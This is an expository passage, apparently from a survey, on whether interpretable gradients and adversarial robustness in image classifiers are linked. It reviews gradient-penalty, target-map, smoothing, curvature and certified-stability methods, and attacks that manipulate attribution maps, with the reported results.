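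The example may be too easy, because a gradient describes a linear classifier exactly. Real networks are nonlinear, but robust training may make them more linear, so that the gradient stays accurate over larger changes. The ImageNet results of Etmann and colleagues and the boundary distances of Wang and colleagues both suggest this. If so, robustness improves the map only when it comes with greater linearity, but in the most robust MNIST networks the linear part accounted for less of the score gap.

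Some experiments have found that robust networks also have more faithful maps. Kim and colleagues warned that a sharp map can be misleading. They cited guided backpropagation, whose crisp maps turned out to be partial reconstructions of the image, unrelated to the network's decisions. They therefore measured faithfulness with Remove and Retrain, which replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. They also ran the opposite test, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels. In nearly all settings, the stronger the attacks used in training, the better the maps scored. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used a related test on four image benchmarks and found that large gradient entries marked useful features reasonably well in robust networks but could fail badly in ordinary ones.

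Both tests measure whether the highlighted pixels help with the task, which isn't quite the same as whether the original network used them. In the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier relies only on the strong feature, and its gradient map correctly highlights only that feature. A new classifier trained without the strong feature can reach more than 99 percent accuracy by averaging the weak ones. Accuracy rises instead of falling, so the map would fail the test even though it is correct.

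## The view that better explanations make networks robust

If making a network robust also makes its gradients readable, then making its gradients readable might also help it resist attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a year before Tsipras and colleagues published their gradient images. Methods such as SmoothGrad reduce noise in the saliency map without changing the network. Ross and Doshi-Velez worried that this hides a real weakness, because attackers use the raw, noisy gradient, so they tried to change the network instead. Many others did the same, and the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) cites 11 works that regularize input gradients to improve robustness.

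### Penalizing large gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez added the squared length of the loss gradient to the ordinary training objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2 \Big]$$

A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the loss by about $\delta^\top \nabla_x L$, so a shorter gradient limits how much a small change can increase the loss. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the gradient penalty. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the same penalty in 1992 for other purposes. The penalty slightly more than doubles the training time per batch because the computer has to differentiate a gradient.

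The tests used small images of digits, house numbers and letters. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the gradients of the network under attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker reuses adversarial examples made against another network. The penalized networks resisted transferred examples well, and generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbations were larger than those used in adversarial training. But the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and examples made against them also caused errors in every other network.

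Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label images that attacks had altered until a network misclassified them. For digits altered to fool a penalized network, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for an ordinary network. People also judged the penalized network's mistakes unreasonable less often, but with so few participants the difference was not significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.07$ for digits and $0.08$ for house numbers).

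The penalty only makes gradients shorter, without specifying what a readable gradient looks like. Shorter gradients could therefore explain both the readability and the robustness. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) penalize the size of the Jacobian, the table of gradients of all the logits, and the later paper found significant robustness to random and adversarial changes. To test whether readability itself improves robustness, researchers have to train networks towards a readable target.

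### Copying the maps of a robust network

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, did this with two extra terms in the loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) \;-\; \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x f_y(x),\, I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m \|\nabla_x f_y(x)\|$$

Here $f_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $I(x)$ is the target map. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way, so the middle term rewards matching the target's direction. The last term shortens the gradient. The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with the weakest values set to zero.

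Because the last term could make the network robust even without the target, they ran several controls. One used maps from an ordinary network, another used the robust network's maps with the pixels shuffled, and a third penalized the whole Jacobian without a target. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under a 40-step attack that limits the change to each pixel.

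| Training | No attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.4 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Shuffled targets | 85.7 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| Jacobian penalty, no target | 85.4 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 59.4 | 25.4 |

Shuffled targets, which people can't interpret, brought more than 60 percent of the robustness gain from intact targets under the weaker attack, but almost none of it under the stronger one. Shorter gradients can't explain the rest of the gain from intact targets, because the Jacobian penalty shortened gradients more but gave less robustness. In a separate experiment on MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10 and 100 percent of the pixels. Robustness fell as the shuffling increased, even though the gradients got shorter.

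So the content of the target matters, but readability may not be the part that counts. SmoothGrad maps from the ordinary network can pick out a bird's head and neck, yet they worked no better than shuffled maps. The useful maps all came from a network that was already robust, and the new network may simply have inherited some of that robustness. (Noack and colleagues tuned the penalty weights for the robust network's maps and reused them elsewhere, which may have put the other targets at a disadvantage.)

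They reply that the method does more than copy the robust network. Training on SmoothGrad targets usually works better than training on raw gradients from the same robust network, scoring 46.6 percent against 39.9 percent at the 4/255 limit. On MNIST, under a per-pixel limit of 0.25, the new network scored 41 percent and the network that supplied its targets scored 32 percent. They attribute this to SmoothGrad maps being more human-like. But SmoothGrad also averages away noise, and a less noisy target could help whether or not people find it easier to read.

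*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) instead uses photographs as the targets for a classifier's gradients. A second network learns to tell the gradients from real images, and the classifier learns to make the two indistinguishable. Noack and colleagues note that the resulting classifier resists certain attacks, but that it is unclear whether its gradients are interpretable.

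### Training gradients to point at other classes

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) try to answer their title's question without using anything from a robust network. They call a network's gradients perceptually aligned if changing an image a long way along them gives it visible features of the chosen class, which they judge by eye.

Their loss compares the gradient of every logit with a target direction $g(x, c)$ for that class:

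$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big[ 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x, c)\big) \Big]$$

Each bracket is 0 if the gradient points exactly along the target and 2 if it points the opposite way. In a conference talk, Ganz and colleagues gave two reasons why this avoids circular reasoning. The network is never trained on perturbed images, and the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the loss doesn't favor short gradients.

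Nobody knows the right target directions, so they tried four sources. The simplest three take a picture $r$ that represents the class and set $g(x, c) = r - x$, the change that would turn the input into that picture:

- One image: $r$ is a single arbitrary training picture of the class, the same for every input.
- Class mean: $r$ is the average of all training pictures of the class.
- Nearest neighbour: $r$ is the picture of the class closest to the input, out of a limited sample.
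- Diffusion model: an image generator supplies the direction.

A diffusion model estimates how to change a noisy image $x_t$ to make it more typical, either of images in general or of one class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two estimates is the change that makes the class more probable:

$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

Ganz and colleagues chose a middle level of noise. With very little noise, the two estimates are nearly the same and their difference is meaningless, while with a lot, the direction has little to do with the input.

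They began with two-dimensional toy data in which both classes formed clusters along a single line. A network trained in the ordinary way and one trained with nearest-neighbour targets both classified every test point correctly. But the ordinary network's boundary ran very close to the data, and an attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The other network had a wider margin and kept 75.5 percent accuracy. The attack could move points off the line, so the result fits the account by Srinivas and colleagues, in which readable gradients come from ignoring unrealistic changes.

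On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. "Euclidean" means the length of the whole change to an image was limited to 0.5, and "per pixel" means the change to each pixel was limited to 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, Euclidean | ResNet-18, per pixel | Transformer, no attack | Transformer, Euclidean |
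|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| One image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 | 79.0 | 13.9 |
| Diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 85.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 43.0 |
| Adversarial, per pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 62.2 | 42.8 |

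A network not trained on an attack came within about 5 points of one that was, but lost some ordinary accuracy. On the transformer, the diffusion targets beat adversarial training by 18 points under the Euclidean limit. They also did better on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, scoring 66 percent to adversarial training's 46 percent. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, so it does worst on small datasets like this one. Against per-pixel attacks on the ResNet-18, adversarial training for that kind of attack did much better than the diffusion targets.

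Ganz and colleagues then added the cosine loss to two existing defences. With adversarial training under the Euclidean limit, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 61.7 percent against the attack used in training and from 19.6 to 23.5 percent against per-pixel attacks. They also tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 43.5 to 45.8 percent against the per-pixel attacks used in training and from 57.4 to 62.7 percent against Euclidean ones. With both defences, accuracy rose more against the type of attack not used in training.

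### Training for stable maps

Maps can also be better by being more stable, and Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved that one kind of stability does guarantee robustness. They consider maps whose scores sum to the logit, as Integrated Gradients scores do from a baseline where the logit is about zero. Suppose an attack changes $x$ to $x'$ and the prediction from class $y$ to class $y'$. Write $I(x, c)$ for the map of class $c$. Then

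$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \|I(x, y) - I(x', y)\|_1 + \|I(x, y') - I(x', y')\|_1 \Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big( f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x) \big)$$

The proof assumes that a map's scores sum to the logit, so the logit cannot change by more than the total change in the scores. Suppose the logits start at 5 for a cat and 2 for a dog. To make the network predict "dog", the attacker has to close the gap of 3, so the scores in the cat and dog maps must change by at least 3 in total. A network whose maps never change that much will keep predicting "cat".

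The theorem is consistent with the toy function $3a - b$, whose gradient map is perfectly stable although its decisions are easy to flip. The theorem doesn't cover that map, because the gradient scores don't sum to the output. The gradient-times-input scores $(3a, -b)$ do, and lowering $a$ and raising $b$ by $\epsilon$ each changes them by $4\epsilon$ in total, exactly as much as the output. The theorem holds because the scores in such maps sum to the logits, so keeping the maps of both classes fixed also keeps the logits fixed. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a readable explanation helps.

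Boopathy and colleagues turned the result into a training method. For each training image, they search for a small perturbation that changes the maps as much as possible, and they penalize that change. The classification loss uses only the clean image. A variant penalizes the change in the maps on an ordinary adversarial example instead. Unlike Ganz and colleagues, they use perturbed images in training. Their maps are coarse CAM-based heatmaps, which are quick to compute.

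On 200 CIFAR-10 test images, under a 200-step attack with a per-pixel limit of 8/255, the two versions scored 27 and 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for both adversarial training and TRADES. But Mądry and colleagues had reported 46 percent for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so the adversarial training baseline was weak. On MNIST, adversarial training did better at the perturbation size used in training (89 percent against 79 and 84.5), while the two versions did better at larger perturbations.

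As a control in the same experiments, Boopathy and colleagues stabilized only the map of the correct class. Accuracy under the CIFAR-10 attack was 6.5 percent, about the same as the 6 percent of an ordinary network. On MNIST, an earlier method that stabilizes Integrated Gradients maps scored 0.5 percent. The control bears more directly on explanations because a person checking a prediction usually looks at the map for one class. Keeping that map steady gave little or no protection in these tests.

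### Combining guidance with adversarial training

Explanation-guided training usually takes rationales from people, often to stop a network from using shortcuts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add it to adversarial training. Their loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{guide}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{mix}}$$

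The adversarial part penalizes differences in predicted probabilities and Grad-CAM heatmaps between a clean image and its attacked copy. The guidance part pulls the heatmap towards a reference map. To avoid having to collect human rationales, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the reference, reasoning that brightness and contrast tend to follow objects. The last part trains the network on blends of two images from the same class.

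They trained ResNet-50s on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras, and tested them against a 10-step attack. The baselines included ordinary training, the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, a method that stabilizes Integrated Gradients maps, and several methods meant for unfamiliar data. The combined method had the highest accuracy under attack on all eight sets. On LabelMe it scored 55.7 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for the best baseline. The baselines did not include the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, so the large margins mostly show that some form of adversarial training is better than none.

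An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, shows more clearly what each part contributes. Without guidance, accuracy under attack averaged 58.1 percent over the eight datasets, compared with 56.5 percent for the full method. Without the adversarial part, accuracy under attack fell to 11.3 percent on LabelMe and about 4 percent on one of the wildlife sets. The robustness came from the adversarial part, and guidance slightly reduced it on average. The ablation doesn't settle whether stable heatmaps help, because the penalty on heatmap changes is in the adversarial part and remained when the researchers removed guidance.

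Chen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and say that leaving guidance out may be reasonable where nobody needs explanations. They defend guidance for its effect on the explanations, citing two datasets on which removing the highlighted regions lowered the network's confidence more when the network was trained with guidance. But this happened on only four of the eight datasets, and on the other four confidence fell more without guidance.

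### Whether hidden gradients inflate the results

All these methods change a network's gradients, and most attacks follow gradients. A method could therefore make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez found this in defensive distillation, an older defence that retrains a network on its own softened outputs. On two of their datasets, the distilled network's gradients had vanished, so the fast gradient sign method usually left the images unchanged. The network looked safe, but adversarial examples made against another network still caused it to make errors.

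Boopathy and colleagues checked for two warning signs of hidden gradients: larger perturbations that do no more harm than smaller ones, and one-step attacks that work better than many-step attacks. Their networks showed neither sign. Chen and colleagues' networks also lost accuracy as perturbations grew, and one-step attacks did less harm than many-step ones. These checks make hidden gradients less likely but can't exclude them. Noack and colleagues relied only on the 40-step attack.

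Ganz and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on whether hidden gradients explain the robustness. They tested networks with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that queries the network's outputs and uses no gradients. They also tried crude alterations such as blurring, lower contrast and random black and white pixels. With the random pixels, the network trained with diffusion targets kept 42.6 percent accuracy, compared with 29.9 percent for an adversarially trained network. Hidden gradients are therefore unlikely to account for most of the first network's robustness.

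### Readable gradients or a smoother network

Ganz and colleagues got 46.6 percent robustness from a single picture per class, which is awkward for the view that readable gradients bring robustness. If the stored picture for "horse" shows a brown horse in a field, the target for every input is that picture minus the input. Ganz and colleagues describe a ghosting effect in such targets. No person would give such a target as the evidence for "horse", yet these targets brought 84 percent of the robustness that the diffusion model did on the same network.

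A small calculation suggests why. The function $f_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_c\|^2$ has the gradient $r_c - x$, so it matches the one-image target exactly. A classifier built from such functions picks the class whose stored picture $r_c$ is closest to the input. With stored pictures $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 0)$, the gap between the two logits at $x = (a, b)$ is $3a + 4b - 12.5$, and the boundary runs halfway between the pictures, 2.5 from each. No classifier can keep both pictures further from its boundary. A boundary with weights $(4, -2)$ through the same midpoint is only 0.45 from each.

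The target thus favours wide margins and slowly changing gradients, whatever the pictures show. A real network can match it only partly, since a network that chose the closest of ten stored pictures would classify CIFAR-10 badly. But the calculation shows how a gradient target can smooth a network without penalizing the gradient's length, which weakens the reply that the method does not act on length.

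Ganz and colleagues have evidence on the other side. By their visual test, networks trained with the crude targets also acquired aligned gradients, so these networks aren't clear cases of robustness without readability. Better targets also made networks more robust, especially the transformer, whose robustness was about 15 percent with the crude targets and 61 percent with those from the diffusion model. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more like the target classes and also raised robustness.

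The weight $\lambda$ complicates both comparisons, because raising it strengthens whatever smoothing the loss causes. On the transformer, the diffusion targets had a weight of 3 and the crude ones 0.1. Ganz and colleagues chose the best weight for each source and concluded that better targets allow a larger weight. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the target's quality from that of the penalty's strength. They report neither the length of the trained gradients nor a control with meaningless targets. Noack and colleagues came closest to such a control by shuffling the maps, but their networks had trouble matching shuffled maps at all. A fairer test would use targets that a network can match as easily as the diffusion model's but that no person can interpret.

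## The view that unstable maps are a fault that smoothing can repair

A correct prediction can come with an explanation that changes greatly when the input changes slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a doctor who uses an attribution map to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second scan looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights different tissue, the doctor can't safely rely on either map. The paper shows how to produce such pairs of images. Many later researchers traced the instability to sharp bends in the function a network computes, and tried to repair it by smoothing those bends.

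### Scrambling a map without changing the prediction

An attack on a map looks for a small change $\delta$ that alters the explanation as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

Here $D$ measures how different two maps are. The attacker takes many small steps, as in an attack on a prediction, but each step increases $D$ instead of the loss. Ghorbani and colleagues used three versions of $D$. Increasing the first lowers the scores of the pixels that initially ranked highest, increasing the second moves the map's centre of mass, and increasing the third shifts importance into a region the attacker picks. With the third version, they shifted importance in a photograph of a trailer truck onto a cloud above the truck, and the network still recognized the truck.

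They compared maps by the correlation between the two rankings of pixels and by top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that stay among the top $k$. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network called SqueezeNet classified correctly, using the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. When they randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

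The random-noise figure overstates how different the maps look. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2 percent of such a photograph, so small local shuffles can replace most of them. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that random noise, unlike the deliberate attacks, did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

### Making a map match a chosen target

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker full control of the result. They chose a target map $\phi^{t}$ in advance and adjusted an image $x'$, starting from the original $x$, to minimize

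$$\|\phi(x') - \phi^{t}\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps all the network's outputs unchanged, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In one demonstration, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a photograph of a dog ended up with the map of a photograph of a cat.

The attacker's optimization needs the network's second derivative to compute how the map changes with the image. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the optimization on a copy of the network with softened ReLUs, then tested the finished image on the original network.

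They attacked six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard image network, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. The six were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, pattern attribution, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the units. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the changes to the photographs were hard to see. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Attacks on three other network designs gave similar results.

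The outputs barely moved, so a defence that checks predictions has almost nothing to detect. The attack also works on maps that satisfy completeness, such as those of Integrated Gradients. The scores in such a map must still sum to nearly the same total, but the attacker can redistribute that total among the pixels.

### How curvature turns the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the manipulation geometrically. On a hiking map, a contour line joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is perpendicular to it. Likewise, all the images that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. An attacker who must keep the output constant can only move along this surface. The gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat, but where the surface bends sharply, even a short move can greatly change that direction.

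A ReLU network's surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks. A simple example is $f(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, which equals the larger of $a$ and $b$. The inputs $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ both give an output of 1. Only $a$ matters at the first input, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and only $b$ matters at the second, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing each feature by 0.01 therefore reverses the map but leaves the output unchanged.

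Softplus is a smooth replacement for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, while the slope of softplus climbs gradually. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp the climb is, and a very large $\beta$ gives back ReLU. For networks with softplus in place of ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

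Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same output, and $n$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1. The distance $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so a path of length 1 on a circle of radius 5 turns the gradient by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights.

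The path has to follow the surface, so it can be much longer than the straight line between the images. Two photographs that are very close together can therefore have very different maps. Under the second inequality, halving $\beta$ halves the limit on how far the gradient can turn, so reducing $\beta$ is a possible remedy.

A network with a single layer, $f(x) = s(w^\top x)$, shows where $\beta$ comes from. Bhusal and colleagues derive the bound

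$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \max_z |s''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$. With weights $(3, 4)$, the gradient can change by at most 625 per unit of distance if $\beta$ is 100, and 6.25 if $\beta$ is 1. Bhusal and colleagues found a similar bound for Integrated Gradients, but theirs also depends on the steepest slope of $s$ and the distance from the baseline.

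The bound of Dombrowski and colleagues shows the direction of the effect, but in a deep network it is too loose to guarantee anything about a particular map. Its constant $C$ involves products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, so it is probably enormous for a network like VGG-16. Two gradients of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so a bound above 2 gives no information.

### Softening the explanation

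Dombrowski and colleagues propose leaving the trained network as it is and computing only the map with softplus. Predictions stay exactly the same. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the two maps move together as $\beta$ falls:

| Function used for the map | Map at $(1, 0.99)$ | Map at $(0.99, 1)$ | Distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1.41 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | $(0.73, 0.27)$ | $(0.27, 0.73)$ | 0.65 |
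| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | $(0.525, 0.475)$ | $(0.475, 0.525)$ | 0.07 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ | $(0.4975, 0.5025)$ | 0.007 |

For manipulated photographs, lowering $\beta$ to around 1 restored a map close to the original. This worked for all six methods, although the theory covers only the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as an attacker who knew about the smoothing could. These attacks ended up much further from their targets, and the changes to the photographs were about as visible as before or slightly more so.

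SmoothGrad has nearly the same effect for a related reason. The slope of ReLU is a step, and averaging a step over random noise gives a gradual climb, the slope of softplus. For a single-layer ReLU network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that averaging the gradient over a certain bell-shaped noise gives exactly the gradient of the softplus network. More noise corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. In deeper networks the maps from the two methods only look similar, but the methods resisted manipulation about equally well. Softplus takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50 of each.

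Like a SmoothGrad map, a softplus map describes a smoothed version of the network, so it may be less faithful to the original. With $\beta = 1$, the map gives $b$ almost half the credit at $(1, 0.99)$, even though a tiny change in $b$ there has no effect on the original output.

### Lowering the curvature in training

Training can also make the network itself less curved. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, describes the curvature at an input. Each entry is the rate at which one gradient score changes with one feature. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure curvature by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. Penalizing curvature directly makes training about four times slower, so they looked for a faster way to reduce it.

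Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also make gradient maps more stable. Large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply as a function of the weights, so training ends up in flatter regions. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved, under idealized assumptions about the end of training, that flatness in the weights carries over to lower curvature in the inputs. In their experiments with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large learning rate stabilized the maps with almost no extra computation. An explicit curvature penalty kept the highest accuracy but took four times the computation.

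Bhusal and colleagues instead inserted a slight blur into an early layer and combined it with adversarial training. They measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower scores mean more stable maps. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, an ordinary network scored 11.0, an adversarially trained one 13.1, and the blurred version 11.8. The blur therefore reversed part of the instability added by adversarial training, but by this measure the maps were still no more stable than an ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10 the blur made almost no difference (2.55 without it and 2.54 with it). On ImageNette, the ten-class subset, it also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4 points.

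The curvature account does not extend to every kind of map. Transformers contain attention layers, which assign each part of the input a weight, and some researchers use those weights as an explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that the stability of these attention maps depends on how concentrated the layer can make the weights on a few parts of the input. A high learning rate allows more concentration, so it can destabilize a transformer's attention maps even while stabilizing its gradient maps. When they replaced softmax, the standard rule for computing the weights, with one that does not force them to sum to 1, the benefit to attention maps returned. They also note that many transformers already use a smooth activation function, so it is unclear how much softplus would add.

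### Keeping the top-ranked features in place

Smoothing also does not change which of $a$ and $b$ ranks first at each input. In the table, the distance between the two maps falls from 1.41 to 0.007, but a person who looks only at the top feature would see $a$ at one input and $b$ at the other with any $\beta$.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that stability should be measured by how well a map preserves the ranking of features. In one of their examples, an altered map close to the original in Euclidean distance kept only 36 percent of the top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92 percent. The choice of measure also affects how dangerous an attack seems. On the ADHD dataset of brain networks, an attack that maximized distance left 81 percent of an ordinary model's top 50 features in place, while one that targeted the ranking left 45.5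 percent.

Their method, R2ET, adds two terms to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{class}} \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k} \sum_{j > k} \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|$$

The features are numbered in order of importance. The middle term widens the gaps between the top $k$ scores and all the others, and the last lowers the curvature, with $H$ standing for the Hessian. The reason for combining them is that two features swap places only when the gap between them closes. Chen, Guo and colleagues proved that the whole ranking is safe from any change $\delta$ with

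$$\|\delta\| \;\le\; \min_{i,j}\; \frac{\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|}$$

where $i$ ranks above $j$ and $H_i$ is the gradient of the score $\phi_i$. If one score leads another by 0.4 and the gap can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no change shorter than 0.2 can swap them. In the softplus example, a smaller $\beta$ shrinks the gap and the curvature together, so it doesn't protect the ranking. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that training on this ratio directly was less stable, so they train on the two terms separately. The result is a network whose rankings should be harder to change, without a certified radius for each image.

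The table shows the percentage of top features that remained in the top group after their ranking attack. They used the top 8 features for COMPAS and Bank, which are tables of personal records, and the top 50 for the other datasets.

| Training | COMPAS | Bank | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 99.5 | 95.4 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
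| Curvature penalty only | 82.6 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Wider gaps only | 91.0 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET (both) | 92.0 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

R2ET improved on ordinary training on four of these five datasets and did slightly worse on Bank. Its curvature penalty accounted for most of the improvement on the two image sets, where adding the gap term made little difference. On the tabular data, the penalty slightly lowered stability, while widening the gaps raised it. Softplus worked very well on the tabular data but had almost no effect on the images.

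Chen, Guo and colleagues also counted how many steps an attacker needed to swap the first pair of features. On COMPAS, the size of the Hessian had almost no correlation with this number (0.06), while the average gap along the way to an attacked input had a correlation of 0.89. That high correlation is partly expected, because the gap was measured using attacked inputs. When the gap was measured with random noise instead, the correlation was 0.31, still higher than the Hessian's.

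### Certified stability

A defence that withstands today's attacks may fail against a better one, but a certificate rules out every successful attack up to a given size. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) adapted randomized smoothing, which had been used to certify predictions, to certify maps. They add noise to the image many times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and replace the highest scores in each map with 1 and the rest with 0. They then average these maps, so each pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it scored near the top.

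Averages over noise can't change quickly. Let $s_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, $\rho$ the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels must stay in the top $K$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(s_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \;\ge\; s_{[2K - i]}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. On that scale, an attack can raise or lower each score by at most $\rho/\sigma$, so it can close a gap of at most $2\rho/\sigma$ between two scores. To guarantee that 60 of the top 100 pixels stay, we compare the 60th score with the 140th. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, they are 1.28 standard deviations apart, so the guarantee holds as long as $\rho$ is below $0.64\sigma$. Each of the first 60 pixels then still scores higher than every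 pixel originally ranked 140th or lower. If fewer than 60 of the top 100 stayed, at least 41 other pixels would have replaced the rest. Only 39 pixels originally ranked between 101st and 139th, so at least one replacement would have come from 140th or lower. But the first 60 all outrank that pixel, so they would be in the top 100 too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 60 stayed.

The calculation has to allow for sampling error. With 50 noisy copies, the usual number for SmoothGrad, this allowance is so large that the two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies. Even then, SmoothGrad gave no useful guarantee without the step that replaces scores with 1 or 0.

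They also found that adversarial training, which protects a network's predictions, did little to protect its maps on MNIST. An attack on the map left 57.3 percent of the top pixels in place for an ordinary network and 58.5 percent for an adversarially trained one. Training against attacks on the map raised this to more than 80 percent, though without a certified guarantee.

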